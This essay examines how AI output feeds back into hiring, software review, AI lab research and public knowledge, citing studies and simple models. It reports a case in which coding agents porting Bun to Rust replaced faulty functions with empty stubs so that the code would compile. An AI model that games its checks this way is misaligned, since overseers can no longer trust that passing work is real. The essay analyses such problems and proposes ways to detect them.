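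Choosing a very different model is of limited help. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges were right only 90.9% of the time when they all agreed. AI reviewers of scientific papers also repeat one another's criticisms more than human reviewers do.

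Shared errors also lead different employers to reject the same applicants. Suppose 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If they chose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When Kim and colleagues gave each simulated employer a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their rejections were not necessarily errors.

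In the same simulations, employers hired the best-rated applicants most reliably when they all used the latest models. Those models made more similar errors, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. However, the simulations measured accuracy by agreement with human ratings of résumés. If résumés and letters no longer reveal who will perform well, even an independent reader can't recover that information from them.

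### Fifty hires and a year's wait

Job performance is a much more independent signal, but it is slow and there is little of it. Suppose an employer's screening scores used to have a correlation of 0.3 with performance after a year, and AI-written applications have reduced this to 0. The employer hires 50 people, waits a year, and compares their scores with their performance. A correlation estimated from 50 people has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 1/√47 = 0.146. The fall from 0.3 to 0 is therefore about two standard errors, and a conventional test would detect it 56% of the time. If the earlier 0.3 was itself an estimate from 50 hires, the chance of detecting the fall drops to about a third.

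This calculation assumes that the 50 people have scores from the whole range. If the employer hires the top tenth of 500 applicants, all their scores are high and differ little from one another. For a correlation of r among all applicants, the correlation among those hired is about

ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of scores among the hired divided by the spread among all applicants. For the top tenth of a bell curve, u is about 0.41, so a screen with a correlation of 0.3 would show only 0.13 among the people hired.

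| People whose results the employer can see | Correlation if the screen still works | Chance of detecting a fall to 0 with 50 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A random sample of applicants | 0.30 | 56% | 85 |
| The top tenth by score | 0.13 | 14% | 475 |

An employer that hires 50 people a year would need nine and a half years to reach 475 hires, and it will probably have replaced the screening model long before then. Pagan and colleagues expect their ranking of models to change as developers update the models.

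Even when hiring results arrive in time, they mostly show the employer that it hired someone unsuitable, not that it rejected someone who would have done well. If the employer retrains the screening model only on people it hired, the training data will include no direct evidence of how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### Ways to restore the signal

Interviewing some applicants at random would show what the screen misses. If a working screen's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with interview ratings, 85 random interviews would give the employer an 80% chance of noticing that the screen had stopped working. At two hours each, the interviews would take 170 hours of staff time. The interviewers shouldn't know applicants' scores or who came from the random sample, because knowing either could influence their ratings. The results would arrive within weeks, but an interview rating is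 only a substitute for job performance.

To measure performance itself, the employer would have to hire some applicants at random, which can be far more expensive. If screening scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance, people hired from the top tenth of scores perform on average about half a standard deviation better than random hires. If the correlation has fallen to 0, random hires perform just as well on average, but the employer doesn't know in advance that it has fallen that far.

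Employers can learn about rejected applicants more efficiently by choosing those whose prospects are most uncertain. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this with past applications to a large American company. Their algorithm gave extra credit to applicants it had little information about. They estimated that the company would have hired 27% of the people this algorithm chose for interviews, compared with 32% for an algorithm that simply chose the most promising applicants. The company hired 10% of the people its recruiters chose. Learning about uncertain applicants therefore meant about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than choosing the most promising ones. However, the researchers had to estimate results for people the company never interviewed, and they had performance ratings for only a small group of hires.

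This method also depends on the algorithm estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If it assigns high confidence to wrong predictions about plainly written letters, it may never select the people who wrote them, whereas random sampling will eventually include some.

The same company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some stricter than others, which made it possible to learn from rejections without extra interviews. Li and colleagues found that applicants who passed a strict recruiter did no better later in the process than those who passed a lenient one. An employer could test an AI screen similarly by randomly giving some applicants a lower cut-off, though this would reveal little about people far below that cut-off.

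Employers could also pool their results. Ten employers with 50 hires each would have 500 after a year, slightly more than the 475 needed in the example. They would have to use the same screen, measure performance in comparable ways and share sensitive records. Freelancer.com already combines results from many employers in its reputation scores. Those scores still predicted five-star work after language models arrived, although tailoring no longer did. But 84% of the people who applied in the later period had never won a job on the site, so they had no record there for employers to judge.

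Newcomers could show their ability through a work sample, a short task taken from the job. None of these studies tested work samples, but Galdin and Silbert found that care still predicted good work, so a task that reveals care could still be informative. Supervision matters because applicants at home could hand the task to a chatbot. If the job allows AI, applicants could use it under the same conditions as employees. Testing 200 applicants for an hour each takes 200 hours of their time, plus staff time for supervision and marking. Marking with a language model would save staff time but bring back the preference for AI writing that the test was meant to avoid.

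## Software written and reviewed by AI

Software has much faster external signals than hiring or publishing. A programmer who misspells a function's name usually finds out within seconds because the program won't run, while an employer may wait a year to learn that its AI screener has stopped working. Some companies now have AI write most of their code. AI systems propose changes to a program, other AI systems review them, and the accepted code is the starting point for the next change.

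### From seconds to months

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code by itself, writes a function for a gadget's battery display. The function should divide the energy left in the battery by the power the gadget is using. If 20 watt-hours are left and the gadget is using 4 watts, the display should show 5 hours.

The compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, reports an error if the code divides a number by text. It does not report one if the agent multiplies by mistake instead of dividing, because 80 hours is a valid number. A test that checks for the answer 5 catches this mistake immediately, but it still passes if the function crashes whenever the gadget uses no power. A reviewer may notice that problem, and otherwise a user eventually will. Some errors can last for years. For example, the function might ignore the battery's age and show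 five hours when an old battery has only three left.

| Signal | Rough delay | Errors it can detect | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Seconds to minutes | Mismatched types and, in some languages, unsafe use of memory | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests | Minutes to hours | Wrong behaviour that somebody wrote a test for | Untested cases, code that is hard to maintain |
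| Human review | Hours to days | Misunderstood goals, poor design | Errors in code that nobody reads closely |
| Users and failures in operation | Days to years | Crashes and other visible faults | Wrong results that look plausible, security holes nobody has used |

An agent's misunderstanding of a task doesn't affect the compiler's checks, but it can affect the tests the agent writes. If the agent wrongly thinks a display should show minutes, it may write a function that returns 300 and a test that expects 300. A test that existed before the agent started work is therefore a better check than one the agent wrote along with the code.

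### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, had a large set of such older tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 he used Claude to translate it into Rust. He was testing a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from his employer, Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

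Sumner chose Rust because it catches errors earlier. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, or from never releasing it. In Zig, these bugs often surfaced only when the program crashed or ran out of memory, which might have taken months. Rust's compiler rejects most code that uses memory after releasing it, and automatically adds the memory clean-up that programmers used to forget. In code marked "unsafe", about 4% of the new version, programmers still have to guarantee some of the memory safety themselves.

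The translated Bun code initially had about 16,000 compiler errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

The tests were harder to satisfy this way. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made 1.39 million individual checks. They examine what Bun does and don't depend on the language it is written in, so the same tests could check the old and new versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code into the main version only after every test had passed on every platform. He also checked that the agents had not skipped any tests.

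Two AI reviewers examined each change. They saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found several serious bugs that the compiler had accepted. Hiding the reasoning stops a reviewer from adopting the writer's argument, but these reviewers, like the writer, were copies of Claude and probably had some of the same blind spots.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, features that had worked before the translation and then broke, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users run, so the file was missing from the list in that version, although the developers' version worked. In another, an agent left a placeholder value that cut the number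 of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests used that many filenames.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. The database company Prisma ran the new version in production and found that it behaved better than the old one, but cautioned that people still needed to review the translated code and audit the unsafe parts. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and published the list in July (Willison, 2026). The names are evidence that Claude Code already ran on the new Bun. The result is a loop in which Claude Code runs on software that Claude translated, and programmers use Claude Code to write more software.

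Bun's first stable release in Rust, version 1.4.0, followed in August. In its September notes for version 1.4.1, Bun lists 202 fixed issues and describes at least 14 as regressions in 1.4.0. One of these made some network requests time out too early. Bun doesn't say in the notes which regressions came from the translation, and the many new features in 1.4.0 may have caused some of them. Version 1.4.2 then fixed a regression that 1.4.1 had introduced. Even a quick fix takes effect slowly, because users keep the old errors until they update.

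Nineteen known regressions are few for half a million lines, and Sumner says the new version fixes 128 older bugs. But the port was an unusually favourable case because the old program defined the right answer for almost everything, and over a million checks compared the new version with it. An agent that writes a new feature has no earlier version to compare it with.

### When the tests are wrong

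Developers also use tests to measure how good coding agents are. SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known benchmark for this, contains 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent sees the code and a description of the problem, writes a change, and succeeds if the change passes a set of tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer considered the benchmark a good measure of frontier models. OpenAI's two reasons were contamination and poor test design, according to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026). Contamination means that models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could reflect memory. This made the benchmark less independent of the models it was supposed to check, because its answers had leaked into their training.

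OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were flawed. People had checked the benchmark before its release, but the number of faulty tests became clear only after a close look at the failures.

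Tests can also accept changes that people would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, four people who maintain software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the AI results for this inconsistency. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

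Some of these changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't solve the original problem. After the adjustment, the share of problems solved was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. But the agents had only one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to criticism. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

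Tests can reject good solutions and accept bad ones, and these errors can partly cancel out in a score, which makes them harder to notice. If 100 solutions are good and 100 are bad, and the tests reject 15 good ones and accept 15 bad ones, the pass rate is 50%, the same as it would be with no errors. But an agent trained on those tests would learn from 30 incorrect results.

### Twice the code for each reviewer

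Human reviewers can catch many of the problems that tests miss, if they have time to read the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the program.

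By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company made up the difference mostly with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Human reviews also became less detailed on average, since the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

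Despite this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If the AI reviewers had let through a lot of obviously broken code, reverts should have risen.

But the revert rate can also stay flat if errors rise while people notice fewer of them. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious defect and developers find and revert half of these, or 2% of all changes. If the share with defects doubles to 8% and developers find only a quarter, they still revert 2% of all changes, but the share with an undiscovered defect triples from 2% to 6%. Developers who have read less of the code may well take longer to find its defects.

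Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so bug fixes became a larger share of pull requests. They could not tell whether these fixes addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, which is weak evidence against a surge in new defects. Slower problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change safely, would not show up in either measure. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a gradual one.

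The remaining human reviews may also be less careful than before. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention. In one study it cites, experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The reviewer's verdict then depends on the tests, so human review and testing are not fully independent signals.

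Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people lose the skills they need for review when they stop doing the work themselves, and that training on feedback from inattentive reviewers can pass the reviewers' mistakes on to the next model. Their position paper draws mainly on other people's studies and doesn't measure how many defects reviewers miss. The company's own data contain some evidence against careless reviewing, since AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging.

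The planted-error test that Kasneci and Kasneci propose would directly measure how well reviewers catch defects. If a company hid 50 known defects in pull requests and reviewers caught 30, it could estimate their detection rate at 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The company would have to remove the other 20 before release. Repeating the test every few months would show whether review was getting weaker, which a revert rate can't show.

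### Code and research inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories have moved further in this direction than most companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the second. Neither figure measures how closely people read the results.

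Public code gives indirect evidence of how AI developers review their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently those who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already low in early 2024, at about 50%, before the paper could detect any AI use. Laboratories may review their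 private code more or less strictly than their public code.

Ordinary product code at a laboratory has the same fast signals as Bun. If Claude Code crashes, its users will complain. But the output of research code is often a number that nobody outside the laboratory sees, and a wrong number rarely crashes anything.

Suppose an agent writes a program to score new models on 1,000 tasks, and the program mistakenly counts unfinished tasks as passed. The old model solves 600 tasks, fails 350 and leaves 50 unfinished, so it scores 65%. A new version solves 580, fails 300 and leaves 120 unfinished, so it scores 70%, and the laboratory keeps it even though it is worse. If the new model helps to write the next scoring program and uses the first program as a reference, the new program repeats the mistake. An AI reviewer may catch it, but a compiler would not, and a test written by the same agent might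 not either.

An outside group would expose such a mistake if it scored both models with its own program and private tasks. The most useful result would be how the gap between inside and outside scores changes over time. A constant gap may only mean that the outside test is harder, but a growing one would suggest drift. METR's comparison of tests and maintainers, an early example, found that the gap widened by 9.6 percentage points a year. This is weak evidence, because most of the widening disappeared when METR looked only at the best model of each period. Outside groups usually have to wait for a laboratory to give them access to a model, so this signal can come months after the mistake.

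A laboratory can get an earlier answer by asking people to repeat a random sample of AI-led experiments with code they write themselves. This is expensive, but if one AI-led result in ten were wrong and repetition always revealed the error, 30 repetitions would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The people repeating the work should not see the original code, since they might copy its mistakes.

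Neither method would reveal good ideas that the AI had rejected. A laboratory sees results only from the experiments it runs, just as an employer sees the performance only of the applicants it hires. If Claude increasingly decides which experiments are worth running, its misjudgments could narrow the research even if every reported result were correct. As in hiring, the remedy is to pick some of the rejected proposals at random and try them. Unlike an employer, the laboratory would not have to wait a year for most of the results, because many small experiments take only hours or days.

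## Models of a society that learns from AI that learns from it

Each loop described so far belongs to one kind of system, such as a search engine or a hiring process. But people also carry claims between systems, for example by repeating an AI answer in a forum post that later becomes training data. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this larger loop mathematically. Their models contain hardly any measured numbers, so they can't be used to forecast, but they show which quantities determine whether an error dies out or spreads.

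### When errors die out

In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, the economists Olivier Bos and Stefano Bosi follow two numbers from one round to the next. One is e, the average error in what people believe, and the other is q, the error in what AI systems write. Four quantities determine how they change:

- α is network amplification. With α = 1.8, people who hold one unit of error pass on 1.8 units, because they repeat and reshare it and ranking algorithms promote it.
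- δ is verification, the share of the error that people correct or forget in each round.
- μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI.
- κ is upstream filtering, the share of the AI's error that someone removes before it reaches people.

With these, the model is

e(next) = me + bq
q(next) = γq + (1 − γ)e

where m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α, b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ), and γ is the weight of old data when developers retrain the AI. Errors die out when m + b is below 1. To see why, suppose people and the AI start with the same error. People's error in the next round is m + b times as large, and the AI's new error is an average of its old one and theirs, so both shrink if m + b is below 1 and grow if it is above.

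If α = 1.8, δ = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, then m is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.72 and b is 0.4(1 − κ), so the filter must remove more than 30% of the AI's error to keep m + b below 1. If people correct 30% of errors per round instead of 20%, m + b is 0.98 without a filter, so no filter is needed.

The weight γ affects only how fast errors grow or shrink. Without a filter and with δ = 0.2, errors double about every 10 rounds if γ is 0.5 and about every 24 if it is 0.9. Errors may also shrink slowly on the safe side of the threshold. With δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, they take about 59 rounds to halve, or almost five years if a round lasts a month.

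The shape of the network doesn't change the threshold. Bos and Bosi find that errors last longer where people talk mostly to others like themselves. They also find that when a few platforms or accounts have most of the influence, a limited filtering budget does more good focused on those few than spread evenly over everyone.

### What the threshold takes for granted

The AI in this model adds no new errors of its own. It only passes on what it learned from people and from its earlier versions, so a society that starts without errors never has any. Real models make new mistakes all the time. If each retraining adds a fixed amount of error u, a stable society no longer gets rid of its errors but settles at a level of

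e = bu/[(1 − γ)(1 − m − b)]

With δ = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and no filter, this is 35u. A 30% filter, which is unnecessary under the original threshold, lowers it to about 4u. Bos and Bosi consider an AI with a constant error only in a version without retraining.

The model also assumes that the filter has access to the truth, because the filter replaces the AI's output with the closest output consistent with the facts. An actual filter would be a fact-checker or another AI model, and either would make mistakes. Suppose it removes 60% of the errors it recognises and none of those it shares with the generator. With δ = 0.2, m + b is 0.88 for the errors it recognises and 1.12 for the shared errors. Judged only by the errors it recognises, the filter looks twice as strong as necessary, but the shared errors keep growing.

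Finally, the equations are an approximation that holds when beliefs are close to the truth, so they can be used to predict whether a small error starts to grow, but not how large it becomes. They also depend heavily on α. Bos and Bosi start from a rule by which each person averages other people's beliefs, the AI's output and the truth. Averaging can't amplify errors, so with α = 1 they always die out. Bos and Bosi add the extra amplification only in the last step of the derivation, to represent resharing and ranking. Whether society is near the threshold therefore depends on α, which the paper doesn't estimate.

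### Whether more AI makes the loop less stable

One might expect errors to spread more easily when people get more of their information from AI. In this model the opposite is often true. The sum can be written as

m + b = (1 − μ) × (1 − δ)α + μ × (1 − δ)(1 − κ)

which is a weighted average of what human conversation does to errors and what AI does. A larger AI share lowers it whenever α exceeds 1 − κ. With α = 1.8 this is always the case, since 1 − κ can't be more than 1.

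| Share of information from AI | Filtering needed with α = 1.8 and δ = 0.2 |
|---:|---|
| 30% | Even a perfect filter is not enough |
| 40% | More than 57.5% |
| 50% | More than 30% |
| 60% | More than about 12% |
| 70% | None |

Bos and Bosi conclude instead that society needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI, provided that errors would die out without AI (that is, (1 − δ)α is below 1). In that case, the required filter in their formula does rise with μ, but it is always negative. Both numbers in the weighted average are below 1, so m + b is below 1 at any AI share and society needs no filter. When (1 − δ)α is above 1 and society needs some filtering, the requirement falls as μ rises, as in the table. Their policy conclusion may still be right, but it doesn't follow from this threshold.

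The result gives little reassurance about AI, because it depends on the assumption that networks amplify what people say but not what AI writes. If platforms promoted both equally, m + b would be (1 − δ)α(1 − μκ). In the example with μ = 0.5, the required filter would then be 61% instead of 30%, and without a filter the AI share would make no difference.

People may also check less when they use AI more. In an extension of the model, Bos and Bosi let people choose how much to verify and assume that checking becomes less worthwhile as AI content increases or gets worse. Suppose the AI share rises from 50% to 60% without a filter. If δ stays at 0.3, m + b falls from 0.98 to 0.92. But if δ drops to 0.2 because people check less, m + b rises to 1.06 and errors begin to grow. AI's effect on human effort could thus matter more than the amount of AI text.

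### How good advice can reduce shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study the effort people put into learning. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People usually learn both at the same time. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something that could help others. She gets the full benefit of the repair but almost none of the benefit of a public explanation. When an AI system gives her the repair, she has less reason to investigate, and the public explanation may never be written. This can happen even when the AI's advice is entirely correct.

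In the model, X is the precision of general knowledge, and a person's precision about her own case is

Y = s + λe + τ

where s is what she knows beforehand, λe is what she learns through effort e, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. She chooses the effort at which its extra benefit equals its extra cost:

D × G(X) × λ × g(Y) = e^(k−1)

Here D is the value of combining the two kinds of knowledge, G(X) is the chance that her general knowledge is accurate enough to be useful, and k describes how fast the cost of effort rises. The gain from a little more precision about her case is g(Y), which shrinks as Y grows. Better AI advice raises Y and so reduces effort. More general knowledge raises G(X) and so increases effort, because someone who understands diseases gets more out of studying a patient.

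Everyone's effort together adds an amount A to general knowledge, and changes in the world make part of that knowledge obsolete:

X(next) = 1/[v + 1/(X + A)]

With v = 0.1 and no effort, a knowledge stock of 5 falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2. Lower knowledge makes effort less rewarding, which lowers knowledge further.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for effort. When X is close to zero, G(X) is proportional to √X, which makes effort proportional to X^(1/[2(k−1)]). Changes in the world remove about vX² per period. Knowledge therefore can't recover from near zero if effort shrinks faster than X², which happens when k is below 1.25. At k = 1.25, a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by 4%, so a trap at zero knowledge requires an even stronger response. With a weaker response, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge but doesn't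 eliminate it.

A simpler equation with made-up numbers shows how the trap works. Let K be the share of useful general knowledge that a society has. Each year, the society loses a tenth of K and gains rK²(1 − K), where r falls as AI advice improves.

| r | Knowledge collapses if it starts below | Otherwise it settles at |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.45 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.42 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.38 | Any level | No stable level above zero |

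Acemoglu and colleagues report the same pattern for their full model when effort is responsive enough. As AI becomes more accurate, collapse occurs from a wider range of starting points, and eventually from all of them. The fall can be slow. In the simple version, a society at 67% when r drops to 0.38 is still at 55% after 20 years, which an observer could easily mistake for a modest, harmless decline.

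As a result, more accurate AI can leave people worse off in the long run, even though each of them benefits from using it today. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately making the advice less precise. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the best policy would be a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. The other, much less drastic remedy is to share and pool what people have learned, which in the model always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely.

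### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, defend the model against popular summaries, some of which claimed it proves AI will destroy human knowledge. They consider the danger credible but raise five objections to the model: its division into two kinds of knowledge is too rigid, AI may produce general knowledge itself, nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and a cap on accuracy is politically unrealistic.

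The missing measurement is the most damaging of these, because a complete collapse requires a strong response. A doctor may keep studying out of curiosity or because her profession requires it, even if AI gives her good advice on every patient. The response probably also differs between fields, so knowledge could decline in one but not in another.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the objection about AI producing general knowledge by also analysing a version in which AI generates new data without human effort. Collapse can still happen as long as these data can't fully replace human effort, but some general knowledge survives it. Replacement is easier to imagine in mathematics, where OpenAI has published hundreds of AI-written manuscripts and a proof checker can confirm many of them, than in medicine, where somebody has to examine patients.

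Kallel and El Louadi add that people may use the time AI saves to work on harder problems and share what they find. If they did this systematically, the mechanism would fail. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts that each choose their effort once, with no overlap between generations. Robbins argues that adding the missing generation would change the model's main results.

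The basic version of the model is also optimistic in keeping the AI's accuracy constant however little general knowledge remains. Kallel and El Louadi describe a loop in which the AI's advice deteriorates too, because it draws on the same shared knowledge. That is plausible, but the basic equations don't include it, and its effect could go either way. Worse advice would do more harm to anyone who still trusted it, but it would also give people a reason to start learning again.

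### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also keep gathering evidence and still get stuck on a wrong answer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI system and N − 1 users who all estimate the same quantity, such as a gadget's battery life. Everyone measures it again in each round, with some random error. The AI combines its own estimate with the users' estimates, weighting each user's stated confidence by λ₁. The users combine their measurements with the AI's answer, which they weight by λ₂. They treat this answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier opinions.

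One unit of evidence from a user adds λ₁ units to the AI's confidence, and the AI's answer then adds λ₁λ₂ units to the confidence of every user. After one trip through the AI, the original unit has become

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units. If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while real measurements only add up at a steady rate. At 1.1, a single unit counts as about 117 after 50 trips, so the earliest measurements outweigh everything learned later. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when both weights are just 0.1. In numerical tests by Qiu and colleagues, the group approached the truth at 0.9 and settled on a wrong value in all 15 runs at 1.1.

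The loop can freeze on an answer that is only slightly wrong. If 100 users make random errors of about an hour, the average of their first measurements is typically off by about a tenth of an hour, and freezing there would do little harm. Freezing would do much more harm if all the users had started with the same mistaken review, because averaging doesn't remove a shared error. It is also a problem if the truth changes, for instance because a software update shortens the battery life.

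Group size matters less than it appears to in the formula, since people and AI systems usually give each person less weight in a larger group. If the AI treats all its users together as one person, (N − 1)λ₁ is 1, and a false belief locks in only if λ₂ is above 1, that is, if users trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions could counteract the loop.

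They then simulated the process in ordinary language. One hundred copies of the small model GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as population decline. Another copy, acting as the expert, read all their opinions and gave them a combined view, and they then revised their own. In one debate, two opposing camps converged to a narrow cluster of opinions after 200 rounds. But these agents were copies of one model with instructions about how far to trust the expert, and people may be more stubborn. The subjects were also matters of opinion, so the simulation is evidence that beliefs converge, but not that they become false.

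Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and GPT models. After some new GPT releases, the variety of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. They consider this the first real-world evidence of such a loop, but they also found cases where variety increased. A new version may also attract different users or encourage different tasks, which could change the messages without changing anyone's beliefs. A stronger test would follow the same people before and after a release and compare them with others who kept the old version.

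The speed of retraining may also matter, although it didn't affect the threshold in Bos and Bosi's model. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that an AI system that updates too quickly on people's beliefs can't reliably improve what they learn across a broad range of conditions, whereas a slower one can. In their model, systems trained on local or specialised data always help, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

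### Fewer public questions and fewer readers

All these models rely on people who bring in information from outside the loop, and some of the places where people do this are shrinking. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose study Kallel and El Louadi describe, measured this fall against similar platforms and against regions with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general loss of interest in such sites is unlikely to explain it. Activity has continued to fall since. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

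The drop of a quarter in questions may overstate the loss of new knowledge. If somebody had already answered most of the missing questions, the public lost little. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that programmers may still be working through hard problems in private chats and company wikis. The programmers would then still have that knowledge, but outsiders could not use it as an independent source to check an AI answer.

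Publishers are losing readers to AI answers too. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks from search results to other websites by 39.8%. Suppose a site earns 2 cents per visit, and a battery test would bring in 100,000 visits from search without AI Overviews. The test would then earn $2,000, but only about $1,200 with AI Overviews. If the test costs $1,500, the site will stop running it, and AI systems will have one fewer original measurement to copy.

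Publishers that survive may also change what they write about. Liu and Zhu model publishers that divide limited space between information everyone values, such as a product's durability, and information for readers with particular tastes, such as its design. Once AI answers are reliable enough to attract readers, those least attached to a publisher leave first. The publisher then gains less from writing for everybody and concentrates on its remaining audience. When AI learns from the publishers' articles, they have another reason to cut the broadly useful information, because it improves the AI they compete with.

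This is a theory about incentives, and the effect is weaker when many publishers compete. But if it is right, objective measurements would disappear first, and these are the outside information AI summaries most need. Counting articles or websites wouldn't reveal the loss, because the same number of publishers could still be writing just as much.

### Fewer people who say "I don't know"

Individual judgement is another source of outside correction, and AI may weaken it even when people can easily decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always allowed them to decline. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so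 the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask it. In a repeat with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, participants without AI had an average confidence of about 30 out of 100 and an accuracy of 28%. With AI, confidence rose to 76 and accuracy fell to 10%.

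Money helped a little. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice less often and gave more correct answers. With a reminder of the payment before every question, they declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but participants without AI declined 41% of the time. AI advice may be harder to avoid outside the laboratory, since search engines display it without being asked. When Marcoccia and colleagues showed the advice automatically, participants with no money at stake declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw no advice.

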